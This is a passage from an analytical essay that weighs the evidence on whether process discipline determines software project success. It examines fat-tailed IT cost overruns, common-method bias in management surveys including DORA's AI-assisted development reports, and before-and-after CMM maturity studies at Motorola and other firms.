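Those two shares may rest on different definitions, and they certainly cover different mixes of projects. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that the 1,471 projects were worth $241 billion, an average of about $164 million. The average estimate in the 2022 sample was $6.6 million.

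The median and the share of projects above a threshold are much steadier than the mean, because an extreme overrun counts no more than any other project. Halving the error of a share takes the usual four times as many projects. If a disciplined process cut the share of projects costing more than twice their estimates from 10.6 to 5.3 per cent, about 400 projects in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios of actual to estimated cost also works, since the natural logarithm of 280 is only 5.6.

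The median and the number of projects above 2 don't reflect the size of the worst overruns, which the organisation still pays for in full. A process that prevented only disasters could leave the median at 1.0, and a project with a ratio of 2.1 counts the same as one with a ratio of 200.

Ranking companies by median cost overrun can give the opposite result to ranking them by average overrun. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe two company portfolios that Eveleens and Verhoef analysed. In the first, with 867 projects, the average project ran 286 per cent over budget but the median project came in 38 per cent under, possibly because estimates were padded. In the second, with 140 projects, the average was 16 per cent over and the median 2 per cent under. The first company therefore looks better by the median but far worse by the average.

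### How far to trust the tail

Researchers disagree about whether such tails follow a power law or a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can also have very large extremes, but its variance is finite. Flyvbjerg's team tested both distributions with the method that Clauset and colleagues recommend. The tests rejected the lognormal (p-values of 0.02 and 0.03) but not the power law (0.18 and 0.27), and a direct comparison also favoured the power law.

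That comparison covered all ratios above 1.0, where the best power-law exponent was 3.2. An exponent above 3 implies a finite variance, so the comparison does not directly support the infinite variance implied by an exponent of 2.3. Clauset and colleagues also warn that it is "extremely difficult" to tell the two distributions apart without a very large data set. In an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, Little concluded that schedule overruns were lognormal.

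The choice between the two curves matters most for predicting how bad the worst project could be, because they give very different answers far beyond the data. It matters less for comparing processes, since Taleb shows that a wide lognormal behaves much like a power law and that a finite variance doesn't guarantee fast convergence. For example, a power law with a density exponent of 4 has a finite variance but needs 543 observations to match the precision that 30 give under a bell curve.

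Flyvbjerg and colleagues also claim that "the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist". They base this on the far end of the tail, because the exponent falls below 2, too low for a finite average, when the fit starts anywhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. By the main fitted curve, only about 95 projects lie above 7 times the estimate and about 27 above 19 times. That is a small sample for such a strong conclusion, and the exponent that fits the whole tail, 2.3, does give a finite average.

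Very small projects produce some of the extreme ratios. The largest overrun in the sample was on a workflow customisation project budgeted at USD 1,500 that cost USD 425,000. A USD 100 million project that costs USD 150 million exceeds its budget by over a hundred times as much money, but its ratio is 1.5, so it is not in the tail. The researchers split the sample into three groups by estimated cost and found fat tails in all of them, with no significant difference between the groups.

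In a separate study, *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) examined 1,355 public-sector projects with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project again had no cost overrun, although it took 24 per cent longer than planned. But 18 per cent of the projects ran more than 25 per cent over budget. A bell curve fitted to the ordinary projects would put fewer than 1 per cent outside the range from 30 per cent under budget to 25 per cent over. The study shows that tiny projects are not the only cause of the tail, but it is not an independent replication, because the same two researchers again drew on US freedom of information requests.

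The public-sector study also shows that low cost ratios can be misleading. Over four years, half of the projects lost an average of 75 per cent of their budgets. Managers can get a low ratio by cutting a project's funding and scope, without any gain in efficiency. The share of projects more than 25 per cent over budget also varied by type of work, from 14 per cent for IT infrastructure to 41 per cent for data management, so a fair test of a process would have to compare similar projects.

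### Missing projects and volunteers

The 2022 sample leaves out cancelled projects because organisations rarely track their final costs. The researchers argue that including them would make the results look worse, which is probably right for the average. The effect on a comparison of processes is harder to predict. Strict reviews stop some runaway projects early, so a disciplined organisation may complete few of them, while a less disciplined one finishes them at ten times the budget. The disciplined organisation's data would then show fewer extreme overruns. This would reflect a real benefit of its reviews but leave out the money it spent on projects before cancelling them.

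The 29 firms that took part were 8 per cent of those the researchers approached, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that firms willing to share their records manage projects better than most. The government data are a partial check because agencies had to release them. The tails of the two datasets did not differ significantly, but the average ratio was 1.4 for private projects and 2.1 for public ones. Voluntary participation could explain some of that gap.

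A more basic problem with using these records to judge process discipline is that every participating firm kept formal records of estimates and results, which is itself part of process discipline. Some of their projects still had extreme overruns, which suggests that record-keeping does not prevent them, but the sample has no firms without records for comparison. The researchers also did not record which methods each project used, so they could not tell agile projects from those that followed one long plan.

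### Whether managers can prevent extreme overruns

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system. They tested the idea by simulating a project with 300 components, two of which were linked to many others. A randomly chosen component overran its cost by up to 280 times, and the problem spread to the components connected to it. Across 5,000 runs, the simulated projects had a fat tail with an exponent of 2.5.

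The simulation included no managers who could intervene, yet the researchers found its results comparable with those of real projects. They cautiously inferred that managers' interventions may do little to contain overruns. If so, process discipline could not do much about the cases that matter most.

The simulation only weakly supports that inference. The researchers set its largest overrun to match the largest in their records, and its power law begins at a ratio of 28.7, compared with 2 in the real data. They accepted the power-law fit because its p-value, 0.07, was above the usual 0.05 limit, but Clauset and colleagues advise rejecting a power law at 0.1 or below. A simulation without managers can also resemble the real world because of the settings its designers chose. The researchers themselves advise managers to identify highly connected components early and give them extra resources,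 and they call for more research on which measures help.

### Thirteen years without a trend

In a footnote, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years their data cover. They tested the logarithms of the ratios for a trend and got a p-value of 0.737, so chance alone would often produce a trend at least that large. By contrast, the success rate Standish reports rose during much of the same period.

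The period began about a decade after the CMM appeared and just after CMMI and the agile manifesto, so by its end many more teams had probably adopted defined procedures. If discipline determined cost results, overruns should have fallen. Suppose 85 per cent of disciplined projects and 15 per cent of the others keep to their estimates, as in the strong claim's example of a process that explains half of the differences. If the share of disciplined projects rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the share of all projects within their estimates would rise from 36 to 50 per cent, which would be hard to miss in 4,677 projects.

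Process discipline could still determine project outcomes if it spread less than the manuals and certificates suggest, or if firms used their better methods to attempt harder projects. Estimates may also have fallen along with costs, so that customers paid less but overruns stayed the same. Each firm supplied only projects from the five years before the researchers collected its data, so the early and late years may partly reflect different firms.

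The flat trend barely counts against the weak claim. Suppose 12 per cent of undisciplined projects cost more than twice their estimates and discipline halves that to 6 per cent. The same rise in adoption, from 30 to 50 per cent, would lower the overall share from 10.2 to 9.0 per cent. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between the earlier and later halves of the sample, so a process that halved the risk of such overruns could have spread through the industry without producing a visible trend.

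## Surveys that link management methods to success

Failure-rate surveys and cost records rarely show how teams worked, so other researchers have sent project managers questionnaires about both their methods and their results. Irvine and Hall note that most later research on success factors in project management relied on surveys.

Proponents of project management methods hold that a standard set of practices guarantees success, according to *Successful projects or success in project management* (Nyman and Öörni, 2023). Evidence for this claim came more slowly. In 2002 the Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers, published *Establishing the link between project management practices and project success* (Cooke-Davies, 2002), which argued that growing demand for certified managers made it "imperative to find the link".

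### A method that accounts for 22 per cent

In a worldwide online survey with 254 responses, Joslin and Müller (2015) found that the use of a project management methodology accounted for 22.3 per cent of the variation in project success. A methodology here means a system of practices, techniques, procedures and rules. Projects also did better when the methodology was comprehensive enough to manage the project than when the manager had to supplement it.

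Explaining 22.3 per cent of the variation in project success corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). If both measures follow bell curves, about 66 per cent of the projects that used a method more than the typical project would be in the more successful half, compared with 34 per cent of the rest. That advantage would be useful to a manager if the method caused it.

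Even at face value, though, a share of 22.3 per cent leaves 77.7 per cent of the variation unexplained and is less than half of what the strong claim requires. Knowing how thoroughly each project had applied its method would reduce the error in predicting success by only about 12 per cent, compared with knowing nothing about the projects.

With 254 responses, chance alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 32 per cent. Vague questions and hasty answers also weaken correlations, so the survey may understate the share. If only 80 per cent of the variation in each measure reflected real differences, the true share would be about 35 per cent, still well short of half.

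Another study by Joslin and Müller, *The impact of project methodologies on project success in different contexts* (2014), gives more reason for caution. They interviewed 19 people in 19 organisations and concluded that the project's environment affects how teams use a method and what they get from it. They also reported that some earlier researchers had linked methodologies to the project's goals, while others had linked them only to the *perceived* appropriateness of project management.

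*The relationship between project governance and project success* (Joslin and Müller, 2016) analysed 246 responses from 41 countries on how organisations oversee their projects. Only one of the two dimensions of governance it measured correlated with success, and the correlation was small. Projects did better in organisations that looked after a wide range of stakeholders than in those that put shareholders first. The stakeholder style usually relies on trust and on judging results, while the shareholder style relies more on contracts and process control. If anything, this result counts against close control of procedures.

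### Agile methods and project size

Two surveys compared the success of agile and traditional methods. Both methods are sets of procedures, so the surveys are only indirect evidence on whether following procedures helps at all.

In *Does Agile work?*, Serrador and Pinto (2015) collected data on over 1,000 projects from several sectors and countries. They invited members of the Project Management Institute and of certain LinkedIn groups to describe a more successful project and a less successful one. They measured success by whether a project met its cost, time and project goals and whether it satisfied the customers who commissioned it. Projects that used agile methods more tended to be more successful, and the link was strongest for the goals of customers and sponsors. Agile projects did about as much planning at the start as others but kept planning throughout. Neither the team's experience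 nor the project's complexity changed the result.

Jørgensen, one of the two researchers who had checked Standish's 189 per cent figure, found that size did matter in a smaller Norwegian survey, *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* People at a March 2015 seminar on software project management in Oslo answered questions about their last project. The abstract reports 122 projects, but the analysis covers 101. Respondents rated how agile the project had been on a five-point scale, and Jørgensen grouped the answers into agile, partly agile and not agile. A project counted as "acceptable" if it was at least acceptable on client benefits, cost control and time control.

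The counts below follow from Jørgensen's percentages.

| Budget | Agile: acceptable | Partly agile: acceptable | Not agile: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 13 of 18 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| €1 million to €10 million | 7 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Over €10 million | 6 of 9 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 3 |

The method made little difference among small projects. Among medium and large projects, 24 of the 44 that were at least partly agile had acceptable outcomes, while none of the other nine did. If method and outcome were unrelated, a split this lopsided would occur in only about one in 400 samples.

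Nine projects are still very few, and Jørgensen calls the results exploratory. They are also sensitive to how people label their projects, and Jørgensen warns that believers in a method may decide after a failure that the project never used it properly. If the success rates had really been equal, about four of the nine non-agile projects would have had acceptable outcomes. Remembering four successes as more agile than they were, and four failures as less agile, would then be enough to produce the observed zero in nine.

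Jørgensen found one comparable study, by the Standish Group in 2016, and was sceptical of Standish's methods. Among the largest projects, 42 per cent of those that followed one long plan failed, compared with 23 per cent of agile ones. Among the smallest, the rates were 11 and 4 per cent. The gap is wider for large projects in percentage points but wider for small ones in relative terms, because small agile projects failed at little more than a third of the rate of small projects that followed one long plan.

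Other studies have examined when a method works. *Exploring Contingency in Software Development Methodology*, an international survey of PRINCE2 (a British project management method), Project Management Institute and agile communities, found that success depended on how well the method fitted the project, on experience and on market uncertainty. Serrador and Pinto, by contrast, found that the team's experience did not matter. *Factors associated with the software development agility of successful projects*, a research summary from the Association for Project Management (APM), found that the degree of agility in successful projects matched the project and its surroundings, and it also rejects a single approach for every project. To show that a good match causes success, researchers would also need to know how well failed projects were matched.

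### How one impression can answer both questions

All these surveys are open to common-method bias, because the same person reports both the method and the result. Someone who remembers a project fondly may recall its meetings as well run and its plans as thorough, and also rate its outcome highly, while bad memories may lower all of these ratings. Method and outcome can therefore be correlated in the answers even if the method had no effect.

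Suppose a respondent's ratings of the management method and of project success both reflect a general impression of the project, and are otherwise unrelated. If that impression accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in each rating, the correlation between them is √0.47 × √0.47, or 0.47. Squaring this gives 22 per cent of variance explained, which is Joslin and Müller's result, even though the method here had no effect on success.

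A weaker bias can also matter. Suppose the method has some real effect, and the impression is unrelated to how much the team really used it. If the impression supplies a share c of the variance in both answers, the observed correlation is c + b√(1 − c), where b² is the share of the variance in rated success that real use explains. Setting the correlation to 0.47 gives the following values.

| Share of both answers supplied by the impression (%) | Share of rated success explained by real use (%) |
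|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 9 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 47 | 0 |

If a respondent's overall impression accounts for 20 per cent of each answer, the method's real contribution is less than half the apparent contribution. The gap is this large because the bias adds to the correlation, which is then squared to estimate the contribution.

Ratings of project success depend on who gives them. In Jørgensen's data, clients judged 66 per cent of their projects acceptable, while people working for suppliers judged only 46 per cent acceptable. The two groups were describing different projects, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in outcomes. Jørgensen also cites an experiment in which people who believed in agile methods found support for them in random project data. Because rated success is an opinion, "reported project success", the term Pace (2019) uses in *A Correlational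 Study on Project Management Methodology and Project Success*, is more accurate than "project success".

Researchers know about the problem. *Does Agile work?* cites Podsakoff's 2003 review of common-method biases and their remedies. The simplest statistical check is Harman's single-factor test, which uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities behind all the survey answers. If one factor accounts for more than half of the variation, researchers treat the bias as serious. Otherwise they usually continue with their analysis.

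Failing this test is a warning, but a survey can pass it and still be badly biased. In the example above, where the method has no effect at all, the impression accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in each answer. In a questionnaire of twenty or more questions, a single factor would then account for just under half of the total variance, so the survey would pass.

Getting information about the method and the result from different sources guards against biased answers better than testing for bias afterwards. A researcher can ask team members about the method and the client about the result, or take cost and delivery dates from company records. Serrador and Pinto asked each respondent about two projects, which offers partial protection. Comparing the two removes the effect of a person's general tendency to give high or low marks, but not the effect of remembering the more successful project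 as better run.

A shared impression is less likely to create a difference between small and large projects. If it pushes every answer up or down, it strengthens the link between method and success equally in both. Jørgensen makes a similar argument about client and supplier ratings, which could shift the level of success without changing how the effect of agile methods varies with project size. The finding that agile methods help mainly on larger projects is therefore less exposed to this bias than the finding that they help overall, but it is based on far fewer projects.

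### Which projects people remember, and who asks

Respondents who can choose which projects to report may pick memorable ones. Serrador and Pinto asked for one better and one worse project. This ensured that outcomes varied, but they probably varied more than in a typical set of projects, which can make a method seem to explain a larger share of the variation than it does in ordinary work. Jørgensen avoided most of these problems by asking about each person's last project.

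The respondents are also a selected group, because people who belong to the Project Management Institute, join LinkedIn groups about project management or attend a seminar on it have already invested in its methods. Researchers also cannot work out what share of the people who saw an open invitation on LinkedIn replied. Jørgensen thinks many companies in the Oslo sample were already experienced with agile methods, and companies tend to struggle when they first adopt them. The results may therefore overstate how well agile methods would work for a firm that is about to switch to them.

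Competence is a likely confounder. Jørgensen notes that more capable clients and suppliers may choose the better method, in which case success attributed to the method would be due to their skill. Institutions that train and certify project managers also have an interest in favourable results. This may influence which studies people commission and repeat, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out, since these respondents answered only once, after their projects. It could explain Joslin and Müller's finding about incomplete methodologies, because a manager whose project is going badly has more reason to look for extra tools. People on a project that runs smoothly may not notice what the method lacks.

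Authors often describe such results in causal terms anyway. In comments published with a summary of their article, Serrador and Pinto said that agile "does lead to more successful projects", but that much still needed to be verified. They added that, since their article appeared, researchers and practitioners had come to accept agile without enough testing.

A meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of separate studies, would reduce the effect of chance but not of a bias the surveys share. The average correlation would be more precise but still inflated, unless the analysis could compare surveys that used one respondent with studies that used separate sources. Irvine and Hall reviewed information systems research without pooling results. They found disagreement about how much particular factors contribute to success, and very little work on that question for projects that build systems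 for organisations.

### The DORA surveys and AI

The largest surveys in this field come from DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how teams build and release software. It looks at continuing work on an application more than at projects with a start and an end. Its main measures are throughput (how quickly and often a team gets changes to users) and stability (how rarely those changes cause failures or need repair). The annual report used to be about DevOps, a way of working that joins software development with day-to-day operation, but in 2025 the team renamed it the "State of AI-assisted Software Development" (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*).

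DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data for the newest report in the annual series, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They concluded that AI is an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

Google Cloud (2025) explained the result by arguing that AI speeds up development, but that the larger number of changes makes software less stable when a team lacks strong automated testing, mature version control (a reliable record of every change to the code) and fast feedback. On this account, process discipline does not produce good results by itself, but it determines whether a team benefits from a powerful new tool.

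DORA's questionnaire is vulnerable to common-method bias. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, the same person reports how much they rely on AI, whether the company's internal platform helps them follow required processes such as code reviews, and how reliable their product is. They also rate their organisation's profitability and market share against its goals. Many developers will know little about their employer's profitability and are likely to answer from a general sense of whether the company is doing well.

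AI use was also associated with lower software stability, and this bias is a poor explanation for that result. Respondents with a good overall impression would tend to report both heavy AI use and stable software, which would push the correlation up. The negative link is therefore more credible than a positive one of the same size would be, though it could still come from a confounder. For example, teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and skip checks.

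A shared impression is also less likely to explain the amplifier finding, for the same reason as with Jørgensen's result on project size. It would raise the ratings of AI users in well-run and badly run organisations alike, without making AI appear more useful in the well-run ones. But well-run organisations may also hire stronger engineers, buy better tools or use AI only where it works well, and the survey data cannot be used to separate the effects of those advantages from the effects of testing and version control.

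The results also changed within a year. DORA found in 2024 that AI use was linked to slower throughput and to instability, but TechTarget (2025) reported that only the link with instability remained in 2025. Over the same year, the share of developers using AI rose from 76 to 90 per cent. Google Cloud suggested that the change came from people and teams learning where AI is useful. Better AI models or a different mix of respondents could also explain it, and the few remaining non-users in 2025 were probably less typical than those of 2024.

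More than 80 per cent of the 2025 respondents reported that AI had raised their productivity. Their answers depend on a judgement about cause and effect, and people can misjudge their own speed, as developers did in a trial covered in *How rising AI capability distorts comparisons*.

Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) drew on the surveys to present seven capabilities it called "crucial for success" with AI. Google sells AI coding tools, so it benefits if customers respond to disappointing results by improving their processes rather than buying less AI. But it did publish the unwelcome finding on stability. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the same research, Harvey (2026) urged engineering leaders to get past bottlenecks such as code reviews. Code review is among the oldest forms of process discipline, so in practice the advice is to change some procedures as well as to follow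 them more closely.

DORA extended its work to financial returns in *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2026), which includes a sample calculator for return on investment. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) describes it as a model for turning engineering measures into business value. To use such a calculator properly, a company has to know how much of its improvement AI caused. A correlation between survey answers does not measure this, and a company that enters one instead will get a precise figure that keeps the correlation's bias.

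## Company records before and after process improvement

Many companies record their defects, working hours and delivery dates, so researchers can compare a company's projects from before and after it tightened its procedures. These comparisons avoid the main weakness of the questionnaires, which relied on one person's memory for both the method and the result. Most of the comparisons measure process discipline by maturity level under the CMM or CMMI.

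### What the levels require

The CMM groups its practices into 18 "key process areas", each assigned to one of levels 2 to 5. An organisation reaches a level when it follows most of that level's practices.

| Level | Name | What assessors look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Nothing in particular; procedures may exist, but teams do not use them uniformly |
| 2 | Repeatable | Realistic plans, formal control of requirements, the same basic procedures on every project |
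| 3 | Defined | Documented standards, compulsory training, peer review of designs and code |
| 4 | Managed | Numerical targets for the process and for product quality |
| 5 | Optimizing | Analysis of what causes defects, planned changes to methods and technology |

In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis, who helped write the model, explained the order of its levels using the example of peer review, in which colleagues check each other's work. Peer review finds many mistakes, but projects with absurdly short schedules soon drop it. A company that learns to plan realistically at level 2 can protect its reviews at level 3.

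In early assessments, US government evaluators worked out a contractor's level from 85 yes-or-no questions. *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 2009) called this "astonishingly sparse" data for a label that could stop a firm from bidding on federal contracts. The Software Engineering Institute (1994) later published a five-phase method in which evaluators choose projects to investigate, visit the site to collect evidence and report their findings.

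Curtis conceded that in a follow-up assessment the staff have an interest in reaching the next level rather than finding problems, so their answers become "canned". Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues reviewed the small body of research on assessments and concluded that they can be reliable, meaning that repeating one gives the same result. But two assessors could agree on a rating and both miss that teams drop the procedures under pressure.

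The test for the top levels also changed. *High Maturity* (Young, Stoddard and Konrad, 2007) described a shift from control charts, which show whether a process is staying within its usual limits, to statistical models that predict how a process will perform. Two firms that reached level 5 several years apart may therefore have met different standards.

### Early results from volunteers

Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994), in *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, published the Software Engineering Institute's first collection of results. They invited 20 organisations that had adopted the CMM early, and 13 took part. Some of the others could not release their data or had not linked their measurements closely to the improvement programme.

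The median organisation raised its productivity by 35 per cent a year, cut the defects reported after release by 39 per cent a year and gained five dollars for every dollar it spent on improvement. Each median comes from only four or five organisations. The four productivity gains were 9, 12, 58 and 67 per cent. The 58 per cent figure counted code reused from earlier work. Without that code the gain was 28 per cent, which lowers the median from 35 to 20. The 67 per cent figure came mainly from comparing two projects that built very similar applications with many of the same staff, so the second team had already had practice.

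Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged that all their participants had had good experiences with process improvement, and that their data came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. They therefore presented the results as a sign of what was possible. Curtis wrote the same year that many organisations had failed to achieve lasting gains after an assessment. The medians Herbsleb and colleagues reported do not include those organisations.

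One of their case studies is more informative because it covers a single practice. At Bull HN, the US subsidiary of a European computer company, a team skipped code inspections. It found that each defect took about four times as long to find and fix in testing as defects had taken in inspections on earlier projects, so it went back to inspecting. After the company also began to inspect its repairs to existing software, the number of faulty repairs halved, even though only about 13 per cent of these inspections found a defect. Perhaps programmers took more care when they knew a colleague would check their work.

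### Motorola's 34 projects

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) reported results from the company's Government Electronics Division, where about 350 engineers developed software.

| Level | Projects | Productivity compared with level 2 | Speed compared with an older project | Defects per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | not given | 1.0 | not given |
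| 2 | 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 890 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 411 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 205 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 126 |

A defect here is a mistake the team missed in the phase where it arose, such as a design error found in testing. The defect rate at level 5 was about a seventh of the rate at level 2.

Projects at level 3, however, were slower and less productive than projects at level 2. Diaz and Sligo thought level 3 required staff to absorb too many new procedures at once, and they called it the least beneficial level for an organisation to target. Only five projects were at level 3, so the dip could be due to chance. If it is real, adding discipline does not always improve results, at least at first.

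Each project also scored its own practices from 1 to 10 every quarter and counted an average of 7 as a strength. In November 1995 outside assessors put the division at level 4. They judged that its written policies met level 5 but did not check whether projects followed them. The table nevertheless lists nine projects at level 5, based on their own assessments.

Many of the 34 projects were unfinished. Diaz and Sligo allowed for this by dividing each project's defects by the amount of code it had completed, which is fair only if defects appear at a steady rate. For example, a hypothetical project of one million lines that is half complete and has 60 defects would have 120 defects per million completed lines. If three-quarters of its defects are found in the second half, when most of the testing happens, it will end with 240. From 1994 the division tried to start every new project at level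 5, so the projects at that level were probably the newest and had the most testing still to come.

Motorola also ran a company-wide quality programme and a separate drive to cut development time tenfold, and some projects began before code-generation tools became available. Diaz and Sligo acknowledged that these changes contributed. They nevertheless credited process improvement with the whole difference in rework between levels 2 and 5 when they estimated a 677 per cent return on investment. They counted the cost of process staff, planning and meetings, but not the hours engineers spent reviewing each other's work.

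### Thirty products at one firm

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher process maturity went with higher quality and, in itself, with more development effort. But better quality meant less rework, and the saving outweighed the extra effort, so the more mature projects took less time and work overall.

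In an earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) estimated that a 1 per cent rise in quality went with 0.45 per cent less development time and 0.61 per cent less effort. According to Agrawal and Chari, in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, the same researchers found that a 1 per cent rise in maturity went with a rise in quality of about 1.6 per cent. Multiplying 1.6 by 0.61 suggests that 1 per cent more maturity saves about 1 per cent of effort through better quality, before counting the effort of following the procedures.

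These percentages treat the maturity level as a quantity, so moving from level 1 to 2 counts as a 100 per cent rise and moving from 4 to 5 as only 25 per cent. The levels are ranks, though, and need not be evenly spaced.

Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, analysed 33 products from 12 years of records at an IT company's systems integration division. Process maturity and product complexity together accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in quality during development. Maturity alone therefore explained less than half the variance, even if nothing else that changed over those 12 years affected quality. This is too little to support the strong claim that discipline explains most of the difference between good and bad results.

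### Severe defects over twenty years

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) examined 7,545 defects in one inventory management system. The system grew to 7.7 million lines of code over twenty years, while the firm that built it rose from level 1 to level 5. The 1998 conference paper describes a similar division and system, so the two studies may share data.

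The records are unusually good because assessors from outside the site rated the firm's maturity and the customer audited the defect data. The researchers counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or broke a major function, and as minor if it was cosmetic or only an inconvenience. They then estimated how the probability that a defect was severe changed with maturity, adjusting for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements.

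Each extra level lowered that probability by about 2.7 percentage points for defects found during development and by 14 points for defects users found after delivery. Projects varied widely around the average for development defects.

| Type of project | Severe share of development defects at level 1 (%) | At level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 58 | 61 |
| Large | 69 | 44 |
| Clear requirements | 64 | 47 |
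| Unclear requirements | 63 | 59 |

Among defects that users found, the severe share fell steeply at every project size, and the clarity of the requirements made little difference.

The development result is statistically fragile. A one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.03, but a two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.06. Maturity and the severity of development defects had almost no correlation (−0.009) before the researchers adjusted for other factors. The adjustment is reasonable because the firm took on more complex work as it matured, but the finding depends on it. The 7,545 defects also came from only about 70 products, and defects from the same product mostly share a maturity level, so they provide less information than 7,545 independent defects would.

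Another problem is that the study measures the share of *found* defects that are severe. That share can fall even if the number of severe defects does not, as these invented figures show.

| Case | Severe defects found | Minor defects found | Severe share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Testers find more minor defects | 60 | 70 | 46 |
| Both kinds halve | 30 | 20 | 60 |

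In the second case, the process looks better even though the software has as many severe defects as before. In the third, the software has half as many defects, but the measure does not change.

Harter and colleagues relied on earlier studies to show that total defects also fall, and they mention that severe defects seem to have fallen more slowly than others at Hewlett-Packard. After nine years of an improvement programme, the company had cut defects per line of released code sixfold, but critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. The second figure may be a simple count, which would fall more slowly than defects per line if the company was releasing more code.

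### Calendar time and the year the level fell

As maturity levels rise over time, other changes that reduce defects also tend to occur, such as better tools and greater knowledge of the system. Time is therefore a confounder in nearly all company records. Motorola's division, for example, was at level 2 in 1989, level 3 in 1992 and level 4 in 1995. AI developers face a similar problem because AI capability also rises over time (*How rising AI capability distorts comparisons*).

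Suppose better tools cut a firm's defects by 15 per cent every year, and the firm moves up one process maturity level every two years. Its records will show about 28 per cent fewer defects at each new level than at the previous one, even if the procedures have no effect.

Researchers can add the date to their statistical model, but this works only if maturity and date don't always change together. If the correlation between maturity level and date is 0.95, only about a tenth of the variation in level is independent of the date, so estimating the effect of maturity takes about ten times as much data as it would if the two were unrelated. Neither Diaz and Sligo's comparison nor the severity study's model includes the date.

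Harter and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations in the severity study. Team experience, turnover and size made no significant difference to the results, and the firm's managers said that every project used the same programming language and none reused code. But testing tools could have improved, and the firm and its customer had twenty years to learn the system.

The firm's maturity level fell from 3 to 2 in year 13 and returned to 3 in year 14, which helps distinguish maturity from time as an explanation. If severe defects became more common in year 13 and then rarer again, a steady trend over time could not explain both changes. The researchers' chart of the whole period shows that severity generally moved in the opposite direction to maturity, but they did not test year 13 separately.

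Such a test would be weak. If the same number of defects were found every year, year 13 would have about 310 development defects, and chance alone could easily move their severe share by five or six percentage points either way. That is twice the change that a one-level fall should cause. Among defects found by users, a one-level fall should change the severe share by much more, 14 points, but the year would have only about 70 of these defects. With so few, chance alone would usually produce gaps of up to roughly 14 points between that year and the two years around it.

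The firm may also have lost its maturity level for a reason that itself causes defects, such as experienced staff leaving or a rush to meet a deadline. The dip is useful evidence, mainly about defects found by users, but it was too brief to show whether maturity or time was responsible.

### Projects that all reached level 5

Agrawal and Chari (2007) avoided the problem of rising maturity by studying only firms already at level 5, the highest level. They collected records of 37 projects at four such firms and tested factors such as staff skill, schedule pressure and the quality of the requirements. Only the size of the software predicted effort, time and the number of defects in the first three months of use. They concluded that highly mature processes had reduced the influence of other factors.

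The data include no projects at lower levels, so they cannot show that maturity was the reason. The sample of 37 projects, only 28 of which had complete data, is also small enough to miss real effects. Requirements changed only about seven times per project after the customer had agreed to them, so the researchers had little instability from which to measure an effect. The firms reported their own figures and chose projects whose size was easy to match to the effort.

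Agrawal and Chari reported that their equations predicted effort and time to within about 12 per cent. For effort, the 12 per cent probably applies to the logarithm, which they used in their calculations. Their equation implies that the typical project had about 86,000 lines of code, but the average was 360,000, so a few projects must have been far larger than the rest. With sizes this uneven, an equation that explains 65 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of effort would typically miss the actual effort by about a factor of two.

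Among projects with the same top rating, size explained only 32 per cent of the variance in defects. The number of defects still varied widely after allowing for size, so the rating did not determine how well a project turned out.

### Critics and defenders of the model

Some critics at the time thought this kind of evidence could never justify the CMM. Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that success stories might show only that people who work together on anything tend to improve, and noted the lack of data on firms where the CMM had failed. In 1999 Bach added that studies favouring the model still did not compare it with alternatives.

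Curtis replied that the Software Engineering Institute would like to run a controlled experiment but had "found few volunteers for the control group". Because companies start their improvement programmes at different times, researchers could instead compare early starters with those that have not yet started. This would at least separate the effects of the process from those of industry-wide changes.

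Bach also pointed out that Microsoft, Borland and other innovative companies would probably rate at level 1 but were doing well. Curtis answered that most of the personal computer software companies advertising in the early 1980s had since disappeared. Curtis had a point, because the famous survivors are a selected group, but neither writer gave survival rates for firms at different levels.

Bach's other example was IBM, which scored well on maturity but had made "a real mess" of an air traffic control project for the US government. Curtis replied that IBM officials had blamed the trouble on bypassing many of their standard procedures to meet an unrealistic schedule. This is plausible, because a highly rated organisation may still have projects that don't follow its procedures. But if defenders explain every failure at a mature firm as a lapse in discipline, no failure can count against the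 model. A fair test would require recording how often successful projects skipped the same procedures.

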